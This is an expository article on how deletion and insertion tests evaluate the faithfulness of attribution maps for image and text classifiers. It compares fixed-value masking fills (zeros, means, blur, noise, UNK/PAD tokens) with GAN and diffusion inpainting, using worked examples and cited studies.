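# Generative infilling versus fixed-value masking in deletion-based faithfulness evaluation

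## What a deletion test measures and why removed features must be replaced

Generative infilling and fixed-value masking are two ways to replace the parts of an input that a researcher removes to test an explanation of a machine-learning model. The explanation is usually an attribution, which scores how much each pixel, region or word contributed to one output of the model. If an image classifier labels a photograph "goldfish", an attribution for that label has one number per pixel, and people usually view it as a heatmap over the photograph. Some attribution methods compute the scores from gradients, the rates at which the output changes as each pixel changes, and others hide parts of the input and record the effect. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) compared fourteen methods in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* and noted that each gives a different explanation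 of the same prediction.

An attribution map can look sensible and still misrepresent the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects what the model did. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) point out in *RISE* that a classifier may detect cows by the grass around them, or a car partly by the road. Scoring the heatmap against a hand-drawn box around the car would then penalise it for correctly marking the road. There is also no ground truth to compare against, because the pixels that matter to the model are what the attribution is meant to find. Researchers therefore measure faithfulness by proxy, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes it as an open validation problem. For attributions, the best-known proxy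 is the deletion test.

### The procedure and its score

If a region matters to the model, taking it away should lower the output. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, turned that idea into a general procedure for colour images:

1. Run the model on the intact input and note its output for one class, usually the class it predicted.
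2. Compute the attribution and rank the features (pixels, patches or words) from highest score to lowest.
3. Remove the top-ranked feature or a small batch of them, put something in the gap, and run the model again.
4. Go on down the ranking, adding to the earlier removals each time, until all the features or a set share of them are gone.
5. Plot the output against the fraction removed and reduce the curve to one number.

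The model stays the same throughout, and so does the ranking.

Petsiuk and colleagues score an attribution by the area under the curve. A good attribution ranks the important pixels first, so the probability drops sharply and the area is small. Samek and colleagues use the area over the curve, which is the average fall from the starting output, so a large value is good. Over the same steps, the two scores carry the same information, because the second is the starting output minus the average height of the curve.

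In the 2015 experiments, a "feature" was a square of 9 by 9 pixels, about 0.16% of the image, and the replacement was uniform random noise. The researchers removed the first 100 squares, or 15.7% of each image, repeated the process ten times to even out the noise, and averaged over 5,040 images per dataset. They compared every method with a random ordering of the squares. Gevaert and colleagues use a similar cap of 15%, because each further removal makes the image less like the data the model was trained on. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) instead uses 100-step curves that run from the intact image to one with every pixel replaced.

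A small example with invented numbers shows how much step 3 matters. An image has four regions, and an attribution ranks them A, B, C, D. One evaluator greys them out in that order. A second evaluator removes them in the same order but fills each gap using an inpainter, a program that paints a plausible continuation of the surrounding image.

| Regions removed | Class probability, grey fill | Class probability, inpainted fill |
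|---|---|---|
| none | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| A | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| A, B | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| A, B, C | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| A, B, C, D | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.61 |

Changing the filling rule, the procedure that supplies values for removed features, raises the score from 0.40 to 0.61, or lowers it from 0.50 to 0.29 when measured as area over the curve. The explanation, model and photograph are the same in both cases.

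A shift like this matters if it differs between attribution methods, because the test mostly serves to compare them. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) ran the test on two heatmaps of a flamingo image, one from the method that Petsiuk and colleagues had proposed and one from Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method. Changing only the picture that supplied the replacement pixels reversed the result. This example shows that a reversal is possible, but one image and two heatmaps are too few to show how often it happens.

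### Removal orders and insertion

The procedure above removes the most relevant features first, but an evaluator can also remove the least relevant first. If the attribution is right about which features do not matter, the output should then fall slowly, giving a large area under the curve. With removal capped at 15%, each order checks only the end of the ranking it starts from, so an attribution can do well on one and badly on the other.

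Insertion, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced alongside their version of deletion, starts from a blank or blurred canvas and restores pixels in descending order of importance. The probability should rise quickly, so a larger area under the curve is better. Gevaert and colleagues show that a complete insertion run is equivalent to deleting the least relevant pixels first, with the curve read from right to left. For example, if an image has four regions ranked from A to D, restoring A to a grey canvas produces the same picture as greying out D, C and B. Because of this equivalence, *READ* (2026), which proposes an attribution method for video, does not run both tests.

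The insertion test is equivalent to least-relevant-first deletion only when both use the same filling rule. Petsiuk and colleagues set deleted pixels to a constant value but inserted pixels onto a blurred canvas, after finding that the blurred canvas gave higher insertion scores for all methods. Their insertion scores therefore measure something different from least-relevant-first scores with grey filling.

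Many recent papers subtract the deletion area from the insertion area and report the difference as the method's faithfulness. *READ* uses the clip's average colour as the fill, *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) uses blurred pixels, and *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its scores over black, mean and blurred fills. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) also uses the difference, but it tests two kinds of perturbation and checks how much the scores depend on the choice. Black, mean and blurred fills are all fixed-value masking, which fills without a learned model of the data. Fixed-value masking remains common in 2026, though inpainters have been available for years.

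### The same test for words

For text the usual measures are comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined for a benchmark of seven language datasets. Write $m(x)$ for the probability that the model gives its predicted class on text $x$, and $r$ for the words that the explanation picks out, called the rationale. Then

comprehensiveness $= m(x) - m(x \setminus r)$

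sufficiency $= m(x) - m(r)$

where $x \setminus r$ is the text without those words. Comprehensiveness is deletion: take the rationale out, and a large fall means that the model needed it. Sufficiency is closer to insertion: keep the rationale alone, and a small fall means that it was enough. When an attribution gives every word a score instead of picking a set, DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words in turn and average the results.

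Their movie-review results show why faithfulness is worth measuring separately. Attention weights, which a network gives to words internally, matched the passages that people had marked as evidence better than LIME did, scoring 0.417 against 0.280 on a measure of overlap. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the text, scored higher on comprehensiveness, with 0.187 against 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random scores.

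Evaluators differ in what they record as well as in what they remove. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) removes 5% of the words at a time over 20 steps and tracks the probability that the prediction flips, so a larger area under the deletion curve is better in this test.

An evaluator can cut words from a text without replacing them, because a language model accepts a shorter sequence, but a review missing its twenty strongest words is not a text that anyone would write. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) therefore treat cutting as one replacement function among several, alongside zeroed word vectors, a reserved token such as MASK, and words sampled from a distribution. The choice probably matters most for sufficiency,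 because in their version of that test the model keeps between 5 and 50% of the words, so at least half of every input is gap or filler.

### What can stand in for a removed feature

Most models need a value for every feature. A network built for images of 224 by 224 pixels, for example, takes three colour values at every position and has no way to mark a pixel as missing, so a removed pixel's values must be replaced with others. Some tree-based models and transformers can skip features internally, but *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) notes that removing a feature is generally more complicated than not giving the model access to it.

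One formula covers most of the options. Let $S$ be the set of kept features, the part of the input that a deletion step leaves unchanged, and let $x_S$ be their values. Let $X$ stand for the values that go into the gaps. The output on the kept features is then

$$F(x_S) = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim q}\,[\,f(x_S, X)\,]$$

We draw a filling $X$ from a distribution $q$, run the ordinary model $f$ on the completed input, and average the outputs over draws. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) call $q$ the imputer in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*. The filling rules differ in their choice of $q$.

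- **Zeros.** All the weight of $q$ sits on one point, so there is nothing to average and $F(x_S) = f(x_S, 0)$. A grey or mean fill works the same way with a different point.
- **Uniform noise.** Here $q$ spreads its weight evenly over all possible values.
- **Marginal filling.** The distribution is $p(X)$, the way the missing features vary across the data, without regard to what was kept. In practice the evaluator copies the region from a random training image.
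- **Conditional filling.** The distribution is $p(X \mid x_S)$, the way the missing features vary among inputs that share the kept ones. Nobody has this distribution for photographs or sentences. Generative infilling approximates it with samples from a trained model, and often uses a single sample in place of the average.

Blur does not quite fit the formula, because a blurred patch still depends on the pixels it was meant to replace.

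The theoretical case for conditional filling is strong. If $f$ gives the true probability of class $c$, averaging $f$ over $p(X \mid x_S)$ gives exactly $p(c \mid x_S)$, the probability of the class when only the kept features are known. Covert and colleagues argue that only this way of removing features is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. Others defend marginal filling because it is easy to carry out and permits a causal reading. It deliberately breaks the link between kept and removed features, so the evaluator can be understood as changing one part of the input and leaving the rest alone.

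For example, suppose that two features are always equal in the data, both 0 half the time and both 1 otherwise, and that the model outputs the value of the first. The input is (1, 1), and the evaluator removes the first feature. With a zero fill, the output falls from 1 to 0. With marginal filling, it averages 0.5, but half the draws produce (0, 1), a combination that never occurs in the data. With conditional filling, the fill is always 1 because the second feature is 1, so the output stays at 1. Removing the second feature, which the model does not use, also leaves the output at 1. Conditional filling therefore keeps every input realistic but, in this case, does not distinguish the feature that the model uses from the one it does not.

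### Lost evidence or an unfamiliar input

The standard objection to fixed-value masking is that the model's output can fall for two reasons. Masking may have removed evidence the model relied on, or it may have produced an input unlike the training data, described as out of distribution or off-manifold. In the second case, the output is weak evidence of how the model normally behaves.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Hooker, Erhan and colleagues measured how large the second effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour. The accuracy of a standard network fell from 76.68% on clean images to 0.5% on the masked ones. A network of the same design, newly trained on masked images, reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of pixels evidently held enough information to classify most of the images, so missing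 information cannot account for the whole drop. The comparison is limited because the new network may have learned to use cues that the old one ignored, and because 90% is far more than the 15% removed in the original procedure.

Hase and colleagues think that this form of the objection is too weak. They argue that, for one trained model, replacing the features clearly caused the prediction to change, and that a model trained on masked inputs would be a different model. Their own objection is that a model's output on a masked input can depend largely on its random starting weights and training settings. For example, a language model might be trained to label single words as positive or negative, and an evaluator might explain each label by replacing the word with a MASK token. The importance of every word is then measured against the model's output on MASK alone, a token that never appeared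 in the training data for the task.

Generative infilling is supposed to solve this problem. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, mention inpainting as an improvement on grey patches, which can create visual artefacts. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) describes the inpainted images as remaining in-distribution. However, the 2015 procedure used noise because Samek and colleagues wanted a region to count as highly relevant if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowered the score. They did not want the result to depend on a specialised scheme for removing information, and a trained generator is such a scheme.

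Another option is to retrain or fine-tune the model on masked inputs, but this changes the model being examined. The methods discussed from here on leave the model unchanged.

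## What zeros, means, blur and noise do to the input

A fixed fill can fail by leaving some of the evidence in the input or by adding something that the model treats as new evidence. For example, an ordinary image network processes a black square as part of the picture rather than as missing information.

### Black, grey and the region's own colour

In a raw image, zero is black. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness Under the Distribution*, give the example of a classifier that separates black cats from white cats and uses dark fur as its evidence for "black cat". An accurate attribution ranks the fur first, but when the evaluator sets those pixels to zero, the image contains at least as much black as before. The probability of "black cat" may stay the same or rise, so the deletion test gives a correct attribution a poor score. This is a thought experiment, but the same problem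 can occur with any fill, because a fill cannot remove a feature that already has its value.

A zero is black only if the evaluator inserts it before preprocessing. Many networks take images with the dataset's mean colour already subtracted, and a zero inserted after that subtraction represents the mean colour. Most of these experiments use ImageNet, a collection of photographs whose mean is a mid-grey according to *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019). Two papers that both report zero filling may therefore have used different colours. Filling with grey avoids the problem with black cats but causes the same problem with grey cats.

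Another option is to paint each region in its own average colour, as LIME does by default. This leaves much more of the image's information in place. In *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, Sokol and Flach (2020) divided a photograph that a network labelled "Eskimo dog" with 83% probability into segments and covered all but one. The probability was still 77% when they filled each covered segment with its own mean colour, compared with 9% when they used black. Segments of nearly uniform colour barely change under this fill, and where segment borders follow the edges of objects, the outlines remain visible.

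Sokol and Flach then compared eight colourings on 100 ImageNet images, covering random sets of segments. Using the region's own mean changed the prediction least, and the gap widened as they cut the images into more and smaller segments. Black, white, four other fixed colours and random colours had similar effects. This gives some reassurance that the choice among those colours matters little, but the results are averages over many images and random patterns, and the black cat problem concerns particular classes.

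### Blur and noise

Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, so it removes fine detail and keeps the broad layout. To measure how much a classifier can do with that layout, Agarwal and Nguyen took 2,000 images that ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, had classified correctly, and blurred every pixel with a radius of 10. The network's average confidence in the right class was still 0.3198, compared with 0.001 for a random guess among ImageNet's thousand classes. For some images the probability hardly fell. No attribution can get a good deletion score on such an image, because the output stays high even when every pixel is blurred.

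Overwriting pixels with noise erases their original values but adds sharp contrasts between neighbouring pixels. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, found that this damage differs between attributions, so it does not cancel out when an evaluator ranks them. They ran deletion tests on ImageNet with zeros and with noise, and included a random ordering of the pixels as a control. In the early steps, the random ordering lowered the score faster than Grad-CAM did. Among the attribution methods, three gradient-based ones that pick out scattered pixels scored better than three that pick out connected areas.

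To separate the effects of scatter and importance, Wang and Wang took the 15,000 to 30,000 pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest and removed them in random order. These mixed orderings lowered the score faster than either Grad-CAM's own ranking or a fully random one. The extra drop probably comes from the speckled pattern itself rather than from lost information, since the neighbours of an isolated pixel usually show roughly what colour it was. This would favour any attribution method that produces grainy maps.

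### Fillers for text

Reserved tokens that can overwrite a word include PAD, which normally fills short texts up to a common length, UNK, which stands for an unknown word, and MASK, which marks the words a model must guess during pre-training. *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* (2022) recommends UNK. Deleting a word moves every later word to a new position, which changes the attention weights among the remaining words, while replacing it with UNK keeps the positions the same. MASK also keeps the positions, but training encourages the model to infer the missing word, so the output may fall too little.

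Replacing words with the PAD token has the same problem as replacing pixels with black. *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (2024) notes that using PAD favours explanations that highlight words far from PAD in meaning, because replacing those words changes the input most.

*Robust Infidelity* (Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz, 2023) gives an example in which replacing more words with UNK raises the probability of the original class. A classifier gave the film-review fragment "The beautiful images and solemn words" a 99.1% probability of being positive. Its words were then replaced with UNK in order of importance. Replacing "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" lowered the probability to 71.7%, but replacing "The" and "and" as well raised it to 94.8%, although only "words" was left. Deleting the words instead of replacing them gave a final probability of 94.6%. This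 classifier apparently defaults to "positive" when little text remains, so even a perfect explanation of a positive review might never change the predicted class. An explanation of a negative review would probably benefit from the same default.

The default can differ between models that perform equally well. Crothers and colleagues tested two related language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on detecting toxic Wikipedia comments, and both scored about 90 on a standard accuracy measure. Replacing words one at a time never changed the prediction on 9% of comments for BERT and 86% for RoBERTa. RoBERTa's behaviour is arguably more sensible, since about 91% of the dataset's comments are harmless and removing words should not make them toxic. Crothers and colleagues conclude that these scores can be used to compare explanations of one model, but not the interpretability of different models.

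*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) gives more direct evidence that such texts are unfamiliar. When every word is masked, a model can do no better than predict the most common class, but models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than that. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) tried replacing words with UNK or MASK, deleting them, and blocking the model's attention to them without changing the text. For an instruction-tuned Gemma model, all four methods frequently produced inputs that counted as out of distribution.

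### Missingness bias

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, use the term missingness bias for the systematic errors that a fill causes in a model's predictions. They removed 16 by 16 pixel squares from 10,000 ImageNet images and, for a ResNet-50, filled the gaps with black. When half of each image was black, the predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The network seems to have classified the pattern of gaps, since a photograph covered in black squares looks a little like a crossword.

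The predictions also changed quickly when Jain and colleagues removed the least salient squares first. Once a quarter of the image was black, the new labels mostly had little to do with the original ones. Dataset-mean grey and random colours gave similar results. Blur caused less bias, but the researchers could still roughly recognise the subject of a fully blurred photograph.

Vision transformers were much less affected. A convolutional network slides small filters across a complete grid of pixels, so every position needs a value. A vision transformer cuts the image into squares and turns each one into a token, a vector that encodes its position as well as its content, so the evaluator can drop the tokens for masked squares. The transformer then kept most of its original predictions even when large parts of the image were missing. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision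 Transformers* (2025) gives further examples of masked images that a ResNet-50 gets wrong and transformers get right when the masked tokens are dropped.

Part of the advantage comes from the architecture. When Jain and colleagues used black squares on the transformer too, it was still much less biased than the ResNet, though more biased than when they dropped tokens.

They also checked whether a deletion test could tell good explanations from bad ones. For each network they compared four rankings: LIME's explanation of that network, its explanation of a copy trained from a different random start, its explanation of the other architecture, and a random ranking. With black squares, the most common fill, all four rankings changed the ResNet's predictions at about the same rate, so the test could not distinguish an explanation from chance on this common kind of network. On the transformer with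 dropped tokens, the network's own explanation did best and the random ranking had little effect. Part of the failure on the ResNet may come from the explanations, because LIME also blacked out squares to compute its scores.

Masking can still distort a transformer's predictions. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, fine-tuned a transformer to detect tumours in brain scans. Black squares over irrelevant parts of a scan changed the model's answer from "tumor" to "healthy" while the tumour was still visible. The shift towards "healthy" remained when they left the central squares, where tumours are most likely to be, uncovered.

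Like Jain and colleagues before them, they measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked and on clean inputs:

$$\text{bias} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{masked}} \,\|\, P_{\text{clean}}\big)$$

Here $P_{\text{masked}}$ and $P_{\text{clean}}$ are the two sets of class frequencies, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when they match. The measure detects an overall shift towards some classes but misses errors that cancel out across classes.

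Built-in support for missing values did not guarantee neutrality either. Sridhar and colleagues found that XGBoost, a tree-based program with such support, could become more biased when they left values missing than when they filled in means. They also propose a correction that takes little computation: a linear adjustment to the model's outputs, learned from pairs of clean and masked inputs. It often reduced the bias as much as retraining did, so much of the bias is predictable. However, a deletion test that uses the correction evaluates the model and the adjustment together.

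### Why each fill has its own best ranking

Fixed fills would disagree about explanations even if no input ever looked strange to the model. A linear model shows why. Let $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, and suppose that the evaluator replaces $x_i$ with a value $r_i$. The output falls by

$$\Delta_i = w_i(x_i - r_i)$$

With zeros this is $w_i x_i$. With the dataset mean $\mu_i$ it is $w_i(x_i - \mu_i)$. The falls add up, so if the evaluator removes all $d$ features in the order $u_1, \dots, u_d$, the outputs after each step sum to

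$$d\,f(x) - \sum_{j=1}^{d} (d-j+1)\,\Delta_{u_j}$$

The first feature removed counts $d$ times and the last counts once. The score is therefore lowest, and the attribution looks best, when the largest falls come first. An invented example with three features and $b = 0$ shows the conflict:

| Feature | Weight | Value | Dataset mean | Fall with zero | Fall with mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
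| B | 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| C | 2 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 0.2 |

Lower scores are better. With zeros, the order C, B, A scores 5.0 and the order A, B, C scores 5.8, so C, B, A is better. With means, they score 13.2 and 11.2, so A, B, C is better. Both rankings describe the model correctly, but C, B, A is based on each feature's contribution relative to zero, and A, B, C on its contribution relative to a typical input.

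Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, apply this reasoning to named attribution methods. Their first proposition concerns zero filling. For a linear model, four methods rank features by $w_i x_i$ and so achieve the lowest possible deletion score:

- gradient times input
- integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one
- occlusion, which blanks one feature at a time
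- RISE, the method that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced together with their deletion test

This result arises partly because the attribution method and the evaluation use the same baseline value. If occlusion or integrated gradients used the dataset mean instead of zero, they would rank features by $w_i(x_i - \mu_i)$ and score best under mean filling.

The second proposition covers a fill that adds random noise between 0 and 1 to $x_i$. Picard and colleagues state that saliency (the plain gradient) and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) then get the best deletion score. Both rank features by $w_i$, from highest to lowest. However, the proof has a sign error. The noise averages one half, so adding it to feature $i$ raises the expected output by $w_i/2$. Keeping the deletion score low therefore requires starting with the smallest weights, and ranking from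 the largest weight down gives the worst possible score.

The broader conclusion holds despite the error, because the best order depends on $w_i$ alone with added noise and on $w_i x_i$ with zeros, so the two fills favour different explanations. The proposition also covers adding noise to pixels, whereas the paper's experiments overwrite pixels with noise. In a linear model, overwriting with uniform noise lowers the expected output by $w_i(x_i - \tfrac{1}{2})$, the same amount as overwriting with a constant mid-grey.

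Wang and Wang use the same linear case to argue that the comparison is unfair. A gradient describes how sensitive the output is to a small change in a feature, while a deletion test with zeros measures how much the feature adds to the output. A method can therefore describe sensitivity accurately and still score worse than other methods on the deletion test.

### Eleven fixed fills on real networks

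Picard and colleagues tested whether the same instability appears in deep networks. They used a ResNet50V2 and a vision transformer, more than 15 attribution methods, and over 20,000 explanations in total. Their eleven fills were:

- five colour fills: zero, a random colour, the dataset's mean, the dataset's median, and the mean of the image itself
- two kinds of noise, uniform and normal
- two shuffles of the pixels, one across the whole image and one within a small area
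- two scrambles of the image's spatial frequencies, one of their strengths and one of their phases, which control where edges and shapes fall

On the ResNet, the deletion ranking of the attribution methods changed substantially from fill to fill. The transformer's rankings were just as unstable across the nine fills tested. An evaluator could therefore choose a fill that favours a particular method.

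The insertion rankings were much steadier than the deletion rankings on the ResNet, but only slightly steadier on the transformer. Picard and colleagues do not take the steadiness on the ResNet as a sign of reliability. At each step, they measured the image's distance from the training data by comparing the model's internal representation of it with that of the nearest training image. About 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, while most of the deletion score came from images close to the training data. Insertion starts from an image that is entirely filler, and a successful attribution raises the output early, when most of the image is still filler. They argue that insertion mainly rewards attributions that bring the image back close to the training data in the fewest steps.

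These results also suggest that unfamiliar inputs are only part of the problem. Deletion was the less stable test even though most of its score came from familiar images, and the linear model's rankings are unstable without any effect from unfamiliar inputs.

Blücher and colleagues proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score to get a more consistent measure. Picard and colleagues tested this with ten fills and twelve attribution methods and found that the rankings still depended on the fill. They suspect that the earlier tests did not include fills that remove a lot of information.

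They considered a fill good if it removed information and kept the image close to the training data. They measured removal by how far the model's raw class scores fell. None of the fixed fills did both well, and those that removed more information generally pushed the image further from the training data. But the two measurements may not be fully independent, since an unfamiliar image could lower the class scores even if the information were still there.

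Some fills also added evidence. When Picard and colleagues ran the ResNet on images made entirely of filler, it confidently predicted specific classes for most of the fills they tried.

### A fill designed for one model

Picard and colleagues propose replacing the removed pixels with pixels from an image that is as close as possible to empty from the model's point of view. To make it, they search for an image that brings the activations in the model's penultimate layer close to zero. The final layer then has almost nothing to work with except its own constant terms. The search solves

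$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi} \big\| f_\ell\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\big) \big\|_2^2$$

where $f_\ell$ is the model up to the penultimate layer, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns a set of spatial frequencies into an image. The strengths of those frequencies, $r$, stay fixed at the dataset's average, which gives the image a natural mix of coarse and fine detail. The search changes only the phases $\varphi$.

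The resulting images differed greatly among the nine models tested. The new fill balanced the two measures above better than the existing fills did. It does not depend on the photograph being tested, so it cannot restore removed content.

Picard and colleagues acknowledge that their search may not find the best image, and that any fill that ignores the rest of the photograph will involve some trade-off between removing information and looking natural. Each model needs its own fill, which makes scores harder to compare across models. A deletion test pastes parts of the fill image into a photograph, and a patch may not be neutral next to a dog's ear even if the whole image produces near-zero activations. A better balance on the two measures also does not show that the fill ranks explanations more correctly.

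### The case for fixed values

Fixed values are still worth using for good reasons, despite these defects. Wang and Wang chose zeros and noise for their experiments to bring in as little outside information as possible. A fixed colour doesn't come from a second model, so no generator's errors can affect the result. Picard and colleagues are wary of inpainters partly because an inpainter could restore the background that a classifier relied on.

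Fixed fills also take little compute. The inpainter that Agarwal and Nguyen used took 0.2 seconds per image on one graphics processor. At that speed, a 100-step test on 5,000 images would need about 28 hours of inpainting for each attribution method, while writing zeros takes almost no time. A constant colour is also exactly reproducible if the authors report its value and whether they inserted it before or after preprocessing. Noise is reproducible if they also record the random seed.

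The defects of a fixed fill are relatively easy to detect. An evaluator can run an image made entirely of the fill through the model to see which class the model predicts, include a random ranking as a control, and repeat the test with a second colour. If the random ranking does as well as the real explanations, as it did on Jain and colleagues' ResNet, the scores provide little evidence about faithfulness.

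## How image generators fill a removed region

An image inpainter takes two inputs, a photograph and a mask marking the pixels to replace, and returns a complete image. In a deletion test, the evaluator copies the kept pixels back from the original, so that only the removed region changes:

$$\bar{x} = M \odot x + (1-M) \odot \hat{x}$$

Here $x$ is the original photograph and $\hat{x}$ is the inpainter's output. The mask $M$ holds a 1 for each kept pixel and a 0 for each removed one, and $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. A grey fill fits the same formula, with a uniform grey image as $\hat{x}$. Unlike the grey image, an inpainter's output depends on the kept pixels, so the evaluator must recompute it whenever the mask changes.

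### Inpainting with a GAN

Early work used generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN has a generator, which produces images, and a discriminator, which learns to tell them from real photographs. Training adjusts the generator's weights to make its images harder for the discriminator to distinguish from real ones. An inpainting GAN learns from photographs with pieces cut out, and after training it fills a hole in a single pass.

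Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, built an attribution method, FIDO, around an inpainting GAN. It searches for the smallest set of pixels that keeps the class score high when the GAN fills in everything else. There are far too many sets to try them all, so FIDO learns a number $\theta_u$ for each pixel $u$, the probability of keeping that pixel:

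1. Set every $\theta_u$ to 0.5.
2. Draw a batch of random masks, keeping each pixel with its current probability.
3. Run the GAN on the photograph with each mask, and paste the output into the gaps.
4. Run the classifier on the completed images and compute the loss.
5. Adjust the probabilities to lower the loss, and go back to step 2, for 300 batches in all.

The loss is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim \theta}\big[-s(\bar{x}) + \lambda \lVert M \rVert_1\big]$$

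where $s$ is the log-odds of the class, $\log p - \log(1-p)$, and $\lVert M \rVert_1$ counts the kept pixels. The constant $\lambda$ sets the price of keeping a pixel. (The paper prints this penalty with the removed pixels counted instead. Under its own definition of the mask, keeping the whole photograph would then be the best solution, so the two penalties in the paper appear to have changed places.) The final probabilities are the attribution map.

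One map takes about a minute on one GPU. Chang and colleagues got poor maps from batches of fewer than four masks, because the gradient estimates were too noisy. An explanation therefore needs at least 1,200 fills.

Chang and colleagues also used the GAN in the deletion test itself. On 1,533 ImageNet photographs, they replaced pixels with the GAN's output in order of their scores and counted how many it took to lower the log-odds by a given percentage. They defined 100% as the fall when the GAN had replaced every pixel, so that endpoint depends on what the GAN produces with no original pixels to work from. FIDO with GAN filling needed the fewest pixels. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that this version may be better adapted to a test that uses the same GAN, much as occlusion with zeros has an advantage in a deletion test with zeros. Versions of FIDO that used two other context-based fills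 still did better than those that used means, blur or noise.

Agarwal and Nguyen made a simpler change. They took three existing attribution methods and replaced only the grey or blurred filler with the output of DeepFill-v1, the same GAN that FIDO uses. DeepFill-v1 takes a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels and a mask of the same size, and returns a completed image. The three methods need very different numbers of fills:

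- The sliding-patch method covers one square of 29 by 29 pixels at a time and records the fall in class probability. It does this at 66 by 66 positions, which makes 4,356 fills per explanation.
- LIME covers 1,000 random combinations of image segments.
- A variant of "meaningful perturbation" grows a removed region until the class probability reaches chance level. It adds two cells of a 28 by 28 grid at each step, so it needs at most 392 fills.

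DeepFill takes 0.2 seconds per fill, which adds up to about 15 minutes per explanation for the sliding patch and a little over 3 minutes for LIME. On an ordinary processor, a fill takes 1.5 seconds, and the sliding patch would need almost two hours. Agarwal and Nguyen measured these times on images of 512 by 512 pixels, so smaller images may be quicker. When they compared the attributions in a deletion test, they removed pixels by setting them to zero. Their experiments are therefore better evidence about DeepFill as part of an attribution method than as a filling rule for evaluation.

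DeepFill takes no random input, so it always fills the same photograph and mask in the same way. This matters for a deletion test because conditional filling calls for a distribution of possible contents, and DeepFill gives only one guess. Chang and colleagues also tried a variational autoencoder, another kind of generator, which can produce random samples. They used its average prediction instead because it worked better.

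DeepFill works best on holes like those in its training data. Agarwal and Nguyen masked each of 50 bird photographs in two ways. DeepFill filled in realistic background when they removed the bird, but when they removed the background instead, it filled the space with misplaced feathers and beaks. It had not learned to generate a scene from an object alone, as it must in a test that keeps the important features and removes the rest.

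### Diffusion inpainting

A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise in many small steps. During training, researchers mix a photograph $x$ with random noise $\epsilon$,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon$$

and the network learns to predict $\epsilon$ from $x_t$. The number $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ rises, so a high $t$ means a very noisy image. To generate a new image, the sampler starts from pure noise at the highest level, $T$, and works down to zero.

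*RePaint* (2022) turns an ordinary diffusion model into an inpainter without any further training. Because the model has never learned from particular shapes of hole, the method accepts any mask. This suits deletion tests, where the removed pixels can form almost any pattern. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Fill the whole canvas with noise.
2. Use the network to remove a little of the noise. Take the removed region from this result.
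3. Add noise to the original photograph until it matches the new noise level. Take the kept region from this copy.
4. Join the two regions.
5. Add one step's worth of noise back to the joined image and repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.
6. Go down to the next noise level, and continue until no noise remains.

Step 3 gives the network an image with the same amount of noise everywhere, as in its training. Step 5 is needed because a single pass tends to produce a fill with the right texture but the wrong content. *LatentPaint* (2024) explains that joining the two regions pixel by pixel leaves inconsistencies, which further passes can correct, and that the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of passes. *RAD* (2025) ran RePaint as a comparison with 200 noise levels and 10 iterations at each, or about 2,000 runs of the network for one fill.

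Blücher and colleagues used a diffusion inpainter of this type as one of five filling rules in their deletion tests. They divided each photograph into patches and, at each step, filled all the removed patches together. The diffusion model is class-unconditional, meaning it takes no label as input, so the fill depends on the kept pixels and random noise. If the model were also given a label such as "goldfish", it could paint the goldfish back.

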